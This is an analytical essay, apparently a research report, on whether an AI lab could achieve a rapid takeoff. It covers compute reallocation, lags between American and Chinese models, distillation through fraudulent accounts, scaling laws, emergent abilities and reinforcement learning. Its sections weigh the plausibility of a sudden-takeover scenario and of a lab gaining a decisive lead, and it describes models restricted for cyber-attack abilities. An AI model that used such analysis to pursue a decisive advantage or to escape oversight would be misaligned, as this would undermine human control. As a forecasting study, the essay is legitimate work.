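Even with long lead times, a lab does not have to wait years for its next chips, because new capacity is always arriving from hardware orders and building projects that companies began in earlier years. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If a system became able to improve itself in 2027, it would benefit from orders placed in 2025.

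A lab can also rent capacity that someone else has built. Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. It estimates, from the power OpenAI has disclosed, that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* describes Anthropic's deal for capacity at Colossus, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. That site has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, and belongs to a competing AI developer. But the owner has to agree to a deal of this size, so at least one other company learns that the lab wants a lot more computing power.

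The quickest option is to reassign existing chips, as OpenAI did in summer 2026 after temporarily pausing some training. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

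These percentages imply that the other models had been using almost three times as many chips as the Astra class, and that about an eighth of all the chips in the comparison were reassigned within a week. They were moved from one kind of reinforcement learning to another, which is easier than taking chips away from customers, and to models other than the one OpenAI had restricted. The episode shows that researchers can quickly find other uses for chips, but not how valuable those uses were.

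Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that outsiders could follow. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its research compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In principle, Anthropic could therefore give AI-driven research about eight times as much compute if it stopped all its other research, without buying more chips or reducing service to customers. The figures cover only one week and don't include the chips that serve customers.

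### A worked example

Suppose a lab has a million H100-equivalents and uses 250,000 for research and the rest for customers. It could double its fleet by building a new site and use all the new chips for research. If the whole site opened at once after 18 months, the build would be slightly slower than Colossus 2's but faster than many others. Or the lab could immediately move half its existing fleet, 500,000 H100-equivalents, from customers to research. The table shows how much extra research computing each choice provides in chip-months, where one chip-month is one H100-equivalent working for a month.

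| Time since the decision | Redirecting half the fleet | Doubling the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 million | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 million | 0 |
| 18 months | 9 million | 0 |
| 24 months | 12 million | 6 million |
| 36 months | 18 million | 18 million |

The new site catches up after 36 months, twice its construction time. If construction took 3.6 years, the site would need more than seven years to catch up.

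Chips from earlier orders would arrive sooner. If the lab's fleet grew at the world rate and all the new chips went to research, it would gain about 50,000 chip-months in the first month and 2.2 million in the first six. Redirecting existing chips to research would provide ten times as much in the first month, but only about a third more over six months.

However, a lab can redirect its computing only once. Moving half the fleet triples the lab's research computing, and using the whole fleet for research would quadruple it. Progress would speed up by less than that. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With the same researchers, tripling the compute makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, so a year's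 work would take a little over seven months. That is a large gain for a company, but a takeoff in weeks would need far larger gains from better algorithms or from AI systems doing the research.

Suppose instead that the lab needs ten times its present research computing to reach superintelligence. If its computing doubled every seven months, growth alone would get it there in about 23 months. If the lab first moved all its computing to research, it would immediately have four times as much for research and would reach ten times after about nine months of growth. In this case, slow construction would rule out a takeoff within weeks but would not guarantee that it took several years.

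The long lead times are therefore good evidence against an AI rapidly acquiring far more hardware. They are weak evidence against an AI improving quickly on the chips its developer already has, because turbines and factories would take just as long to build whether or not this happened.

A lab would also lose revenue by redirecting its chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. If a company of that size took two thirds of its chips away from customers, as in the example, and its revenue fell in proportion, it would lose about $2.6 billion a month. It could probably afford that for a few months if it expected a decisive lead, though its lenders might object. Customers would notice the worse service, but they might mistake it for an ordinary shortage. In April 2026 Anthropic's paying customers were already running into usage limits and outages because demand had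 outgrown its servers, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

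## How far ahead is the leader, and how soon do rivals catch up?

If a lab pulled ahead by moving its chips from customers to research, its lead would last only until rivals reproduced the results. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level, and most estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. A lag of that length matters more the faster the leader is improving.

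### How to measure a lag in months

Any single test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

V4 Pro, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, was between five and ten months behind the leading models, depending on how the lag is measured. One method is to find when the leading model last scored as low. V4 Pro scored 149.7 in Epoch AI's data, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and 153.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November. If the 0.3-point difference from GPT-5 counts, V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind. If scores within one point count as equal, it had caught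 up with GPT-5, and the lag is the five months since Gemini 3 Pro's release. Another method is to divide the gap in points by the usual yearly gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model that week, was 11.6 points ahead, which is ten months at 14 points a year.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro with a method borrowed from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit this rule:

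probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's rescaled version, each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5 and estimated the lag at about eight months.

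The estimated gap depends as much on the choice of tests as on the arithmetic. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance, found much larger gaps on tests that DeepSeek had left out. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on an unpublished programming test V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, a larger gap than its reported test results suggested.

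### The gap between labs

The table shows each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data up to mid-June 2026, with the gap converted to months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | under 1 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
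| Meta (US) | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

Epoch AI's scores are uncertain enough that its range for GPT-5.5 Pro (158.4 to 170.3) overlaps with its range for Gemini 3.1 Pro (152.5 to 163.0). Even so, xAI's best model scored surprisingly low. xAI built the largest known data centre, but four Chinese labs with far fewer chips have models that scored higher, so a rival needs more than computing power to keep up.

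By November 2026 OpenAI and Google had newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index and found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was a small improvement on its predecessor. In Epoch AI's June data, "near-parity" describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than it describes the top three American labs together.

### The gap between countries, and between open and closed models

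Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. A separate estimate puts open-weight models only three months behind closed ones over nearly the same period. Almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the second estimate is lower partly because it includes American open models, such as Meta's Llama series, and partly because it uses a more generous rule for deciding when a model has caught up.

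Epoch AI applied that rule again to the period from January to late May 2026. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, but would have been six if the open model had needed a strictly higher score. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

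Later tests gave similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cybersecurity it matched a model from February, a lag of four months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the best open models trailing by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

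Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, then appeared to close most of the gap in one release. Its Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier. On a private test of office work, it came second to Fable 5. It beat Fable 5 at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce.

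Cybersecurity tests a week later gave different results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models had to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The lag therefore depends heavily on the skill, and the average lag can be much smaller than the lag in an ability that would matter in a takeover.

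Caixin Global (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. That figure can't be converted into a length of time, because gaining a few points near the top of a test can take as long as gaining twenty in the middle.

By late November opinion had shifted again, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. All these estimates exclude models that the leading labs have built but not released, so the true gaps are probably larger.

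### How long earlier leads lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the index for about a year. Google and Anthropic had comparable models by early 2024, and the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Rivals caught up even though OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built the model. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, scored seven points higher than the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

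No lead since then has lasted nearly as long. The second longest, a little over three months, belonged to o1, OpenAI's first large model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI showed a preview in September 2024 and made the full version available to developers on 17 December. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned in the same way, on 20 January 2025, four months after the preview and five weeks after the full version.

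Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended o1's lead on the index in late March. R1, which became famous as the model that caught up with OpenAI, scored slightly below o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released 11 days after R1. R1 matters here mainly because its developer reproduced a new method within months, although OpenAI had kept the details secret.

The o1 episode is fairly strong evidence against the premise that rivals cannot copy a decisive advance in time. Training models to reason was as close to a crucial insight as anything since 2020, and at least two competitors were doing it too within about six months. The evidence would be stronger if the methods had been harder to guess, but reinforcement learning was already well known, and several labs may have been working on similar ideas before OpenAI previewed o1.

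### How rivals copy an advance

A developer can hardly sell a product without revealing that it works, and knowing that saves rivals a lot of effort. Before o1 came out in September 2024, a lab that wanted to spend heavily on training models to reason had to weigh the risk that it would gain nothing. Afterward, it could commit the chips and look for a method that gave similar results.

Labs can often learn a rival's methods from its published papers. DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper and released the model's weights, so other labs could study both. American and Chinese labs can read each other's papers. A leading lab can stop publishing, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-4, but others can still publish similar ideas.

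People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 11 points below the best model on Epoch AI's index. That summer, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors, often for very high pay. A year after Llama 4, Meta's Muse Spark was about three points behind the best released model. Meta had also spent heavily on chips, so hiring explains only part of the recovery.

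Rivals can also catch up through shared suppliers, though more slowly. The leading labs buy from many of the same chip makers and cloud companies, and they hire contractors to write training tasks. A contractor who has built programming environments for one lab knows what that lab considers worth training on, and can offer something similar to the next customer. Theft is the fastest way to catch up, since anyone who stole a finished model's parameters would have the leader's system as soon as they could find chips to run it.

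### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. These answers are high-quality training data that would otherwise take skilled people or expensive experiments to produce, but they don't reveal the stronger model's parameters or how its developer trained it. Distillation works only on models that the leader sells or otherwise makes available.

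OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competition as one reason. After R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not stand out among busy customers. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect such activity, made it harder to open fraudulent accounts and shared what it knew with other companies.

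These defences seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. However, the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and new American restrictions on renting advanced chips overseas took effect in the same month. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely.

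The defences are also incomplete. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* describes Chinese labs as a growing group of customers for the model.

If distillation explains much of the short Chinese lag, then the leading labs have been helping their rivals keep up by selling access to their models. A lab that began to improve very quickly could keep its newest model to itself, and rivals could then no longer train on that model's outputs. The lag in a takeoff could therefore be longer than the lags measured so far.

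### What a six-month lead is worth

A lag in time becomes a lead in ability when it is multiplied by the leader's pace:

lead in ability = lag in time × speed of the leader's progress

Epoch AI found that progress on its index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024. Models that did not reason at length had improved by about 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the reasoning models that followed. At those rates, a six-month lag now means a gap of seven points, up from three. The average lag of open models was three months up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so faster copying did not offset the larger gap.

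Now suppose that AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, while its closest rival is six months behind and still moving at the ordinary pace. After six months, the leader has made 60 months of ordinary progress, and the rival has only reached the point where the leader sped up. If the rival then also speeds up tenfold, it stays six months behind on the calendar, but that gap now equals 60 months of ordinary progress. At 14 points a year, that is 70 points, about twice the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, although the index may mean little so far beyond today's tests.

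The opposing argument is that the rival would have AI too. A lab six months behind has roughly the system the leader had six months earlier, and that system should also speed up research. The table shows the leader's advantage, in months of ordinary progress, under three assumptions about how much the rival's AI helps before the rival reaches the leader's starting point. After that, the rival moves ten times as fast in every case.

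| Rival's speed at first | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 15 | 33 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 times as fast | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 times as fast | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the rival speeds up fivefold, it reaches the leader's starting point in about five weeks, and the leader's advantage never exceeds a year of ordinary progress. If the rival speeds up tenfold, the advantage doesn't grow at all, and the calendar lag shrinks to 18 days. The same initial six-month lag can therefore lead to an advantage of six months or five years of ordinary progress.

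The result depends mostly on how suddenly AI becomes useful for research. If each generation helps somewhat more than the last, a rival with slightly older AI gets most of the benefit, and the lower rows of the table are more realistic. The top row requires usefulness to jump at a threshold that the leader's system has crossed and the rival's has not. Computing power also matters, because a lab with a tenth as much can run far fewer AI researchers, even if each one is just as good. That makes the lower rows more plausible for Anthropic chasing OpenAI than for DeepSeek chasing either.

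The Council on Foreign Relations suggested in spring 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. The measured lags don't yet show this clearly. Open models' lag grew by a month on the general index but shrank on cybersecurity tasks, and both changes are small compared with the differences between methods of measuring the lag. Lags of a few months are good evidence that no lab has had a decisive lead so far, but only weak evidence about how large a lead would become if one lab's research suddenly sped up.

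## Do AI abilities grow smoothly or in jumps?

The value of a six-month lead depends mostly on whether AI becomes useful for research gradually or all at once. Since 2020, pretraining loss has fallen along a predictable curve as developers have added compute, and combined scores such as the ECI have risen without a very large jump. But success rates on particular tasks have sometimes risen from almost zero to nearly 100% within a year.

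### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent α determines how much extra compute helps. Kaplan and colleagues measured it at about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. They found curves of the same form for the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Weng (2026) points out in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so it is easy to extend.

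Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a fuller formula to more than 400 training runs, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fragments of training text, and A and B are constants. E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Enlarging a model without adding text shrinks only the middle term. DeepMind did roughly this with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion fragments of text. Its successor, Chinchilla, used about the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion fragments. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. The power law still held, but the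 2020 advice about how to divide the compute was wrong.

OpenAI used such curves to predict GPT-4's final loss from training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. More recently, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the start-up Magic, reported four training runs that used the same method. It measured loss in bits per byte, which allows for differences in how models split up text. The loss was 0.890 at 10^21 operations, 0.770 at 10^22, 0.647 at 10^23 and 0.587 at 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by between 9% and 16%. The last reduction was the smallest, but the loss was still falling.

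Magic also projects that it could match the loss of four leading open-weight models with between 15 and 127 times less compute. These are the company's own figures on data it chose. If they are right, a better method put the company on a much lower curve of loss against compute. A scaling law predicts the effect of adding compute to an existing method, but it cannot predict when someone will find a better one.

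### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In autumn 2024 headlines said scaling was dead, and OpenAI's large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people the following February, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. Outsiders could not check whether scaling had stopped working, because the leading labs kept their loss figures secret until late 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was the first to publish them, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

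OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for the same loss. Raschka explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging this over every token (a word or part of a word) in the text gives the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

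The table converts some of OpenAI's figures back into a typical probability (a geometric mean). 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) and 机器之心 report these figures. The test text is a sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in the models' training data.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
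| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Most of the fall in log-perplexity came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the released models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend show a speedup of four to ten times.

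This is the most striking acceleration in any published measure of AI progress, but it may not reflect a sudden change in what researchers can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments, and may not have corrected for it. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the change could make the earlier trend look flatter than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole shape of the trend was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

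A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. Five or six months passed between the resulting model and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for one or more larger training runs. If this explanation is right, the steep section would end once OpenAI had worked through the backlog of research.

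Anthropic's figures, published two weeks later, give this explanation some support. They come from different text, so only the shape of the curve can be compared with OpenAI's.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
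| Strongest unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.022 a year, hardly any faster. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Ending with the unreleased model instead gives 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate, but that compares a model on the day of its release with one that customers have not yet seen. Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR also thinks Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If a new discovery had suddenly made pretraining seven times as productive everywhere, the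 fall in Anthropic's loss should have sped up more.

The curves show that pretraining has continued to improve, but they don't directly test whether the old power law still holds, because neither company plotted its loss against training compute. Raschka would still like to see that plot.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan says that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it sets only a minimum for that strength, because reinforcement learning can make models with nearly equal loss very different in ability. The ECI and METR's capability index also did not bend when OpenAI's loss did. METR researchers hypothesize that scores also depend on how well a model uses additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that this skill improved at different times from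 the loss.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues argued that larger models have some abilities that smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted these abilities from the smaller models' results. In simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. They collected dozens of such cases. If abilities really appeared this way, a lab could train a slightly larger model and get qualitatively new abilities.

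In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came from the scoring. The arithmetic tests gave a point only if the whole answer was right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time produces the full answer only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95%, 77% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became gradual slopes. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two strict scoring rules. The researchers could also make image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

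The reply explained many of the original cases, but not all later ones. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tracked their results during training. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used gradual scores. A model's size mattered less than its loss.

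On other tests, accuracy is predictable. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, an Apple study, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, as long as the ratio of training text to parameters stays the same. This helps a lab forecast its next model's accuracy on familiar tests, but it is less helpful for an ability that no smaller model shows at all, because there is nothing to fit a curve to.

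A smooth loss curve may consist of many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns a huge number of separate skills, each fairly abruptly and common ones first, so that the loss averaged over all text falls as a power law. In that case, the curve would be smooth because each skill contributes little to it, even one that might matter a great deal in the world.

### Small gains in reliability

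Strict scoring can make progress on an arithmetic test look misleadingly sudden, but many real tasks also require every step to be right. A program with one bad line may not run, and an attack on a computer network usually fails if the attacker cannot complete an essential step. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing the task is p^n.

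| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each row has a tenth as many errors as the one above, which could be the result of steady improvement. Judged only by the 100-step task, models go from useless to dependable in two generations, and the same change comes one generation later on the 1,000-step task. The length of task that a model completes half the time also grows tenfold with each row, from about 7 steps to 69 to 693, which is one reason to measure time horizons. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so their success usually rises less steeply than this.

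Pachocki describes something similar in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When log-perplexity fell to about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's internal messages. A proof with a gap does not count as a solution, so small improvements could have produced this sudden change, although the models' reinforcement learning had also improved. According to 虎嗅网, Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 without knowing what they will be, and thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining research is possible as early as 2027. OpenAI was at 0.732 in November 2026 and would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or about a year and a half at the old one.

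Yudkowsky, as quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This matters more for the sudden-takeover scenario than the dispute over scoring does, because a lab can forecast its next model's loss quite accurately and still be surprised by what the model does.

Feedback can produce a sharper threshold than reliability can. In the nuclear pile that Yudkowsky uses as an example, each neutron releases k more on average. If k is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. If k is above 1, the number keeps growing until something stops it. An engineer who raised k in tiny, equal steps would see modest results until k was close to 1. Whether AI research has a threshold of this kind depends on how strongly AI speeds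 up its own development, which a loss curve does not measure.

### ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Mythos Preview

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

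ARC-AGI-3 is too new to have a long trend line, but scores on it appear to be rising faster than they did on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to between 70% and 79% in eight months. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% about 18 months later.

This is the largest recent jump on a well-known test, and it happened on tasks chosen to resist the usual methods. Some of it was predictable, though. Designers of hard new tests look for tasks that current models fail, so scores start at the bottom of the curve, where a small gain in ability has little effect, and then pass through the steep middle. The setup also added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score. At least two companies made most of the climb within the same eight months, so a secret insight at one lab is an unlikely explanation.

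Claude Mythos Preview is a better example of one company getting ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. The model reached that level about seven months earlier than the trend in previous results predicted. It was unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws in practice.

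Anthropic's loss curve showed no sign of this beforehand. Mythos Preview's loss was 0.250, higher than the roughly 0.229 it would have reached by April 2026 if loss had kept falling as quickly as it did between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Exploiting a flaw usually requires a chain of steps that all have to work, so a modest gain in reliability may have made a large difference. Finding a flaw can depend on one good observation, which might explain why the gain there was harder to see. Training aimed at coding is another possible reason.

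Seven months is about the average gap between American and Chinese models from 2023 to 2025. A rival already six months behind would have fallen about 13 months behind in this one skill. That is enough to matter for security, and Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so they could fix their software first. But it is much less than the classic scenario requires, which is years of progress in a few weeks.

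### How much smooth progress rules out

The evidence counts against the idea that single insights often produce enormous jumps. If insights worth several years of ordinary progress arrived at random, once every two years on average, the chance of seeing none between 2020 and 2026 would be about 5%. The chance would be 55% if they came once every ten years, and 74% if they came once every twenty. Six years without one is therefore strong evidence against frequent jumps but only weak evidence against a rare one. Byrnes's argument requires only one such jump, and he expects it to come from a different kind of algorithm, whose progress would not appear on these curves.

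Training models to reason was the best candidate for such an insight in this period, but even that made ECI scores rise faster without a sudden jump.

Smooth progress can also speed up greatly before anyone is sure that it has changed. If the ECI's growth rate of 14 points a year began to double every six months, the index would gain about 150 points over the next two years, compared with 28 at the present rate, without a large jump from one model to the next. After the first six months, it would have gained ten points instead of seven. That three-point difference is much smaller than Epoch AI's range for a single model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is 12 points wide.

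## How much did reinforcement learning speed up progress?

The clearest change in the pace of AI progress since 2020 came in 2024, when labs began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have since risen about twice as fast as before. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every four months, instead of every seven.

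### How training on checkable tasks works

DeepSeek described the steps in its paper on R1, the model that reproduced OpenAI's o1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several separate attempts, with some randomness in the wording so that they differ. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests. The training procedure then works out how each attempt did relative to the others:

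advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Gradient descent then makes every token of the correct attempts slightly more likely and every token of the wrong ones slightly less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Nobody has to write an example solution or grade individual steps.

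If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that the eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This chance is 99% when p is 50%, but 8% when p is 1% and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, and a better pretrained model can learn from problems that a weaker one almost never solves.

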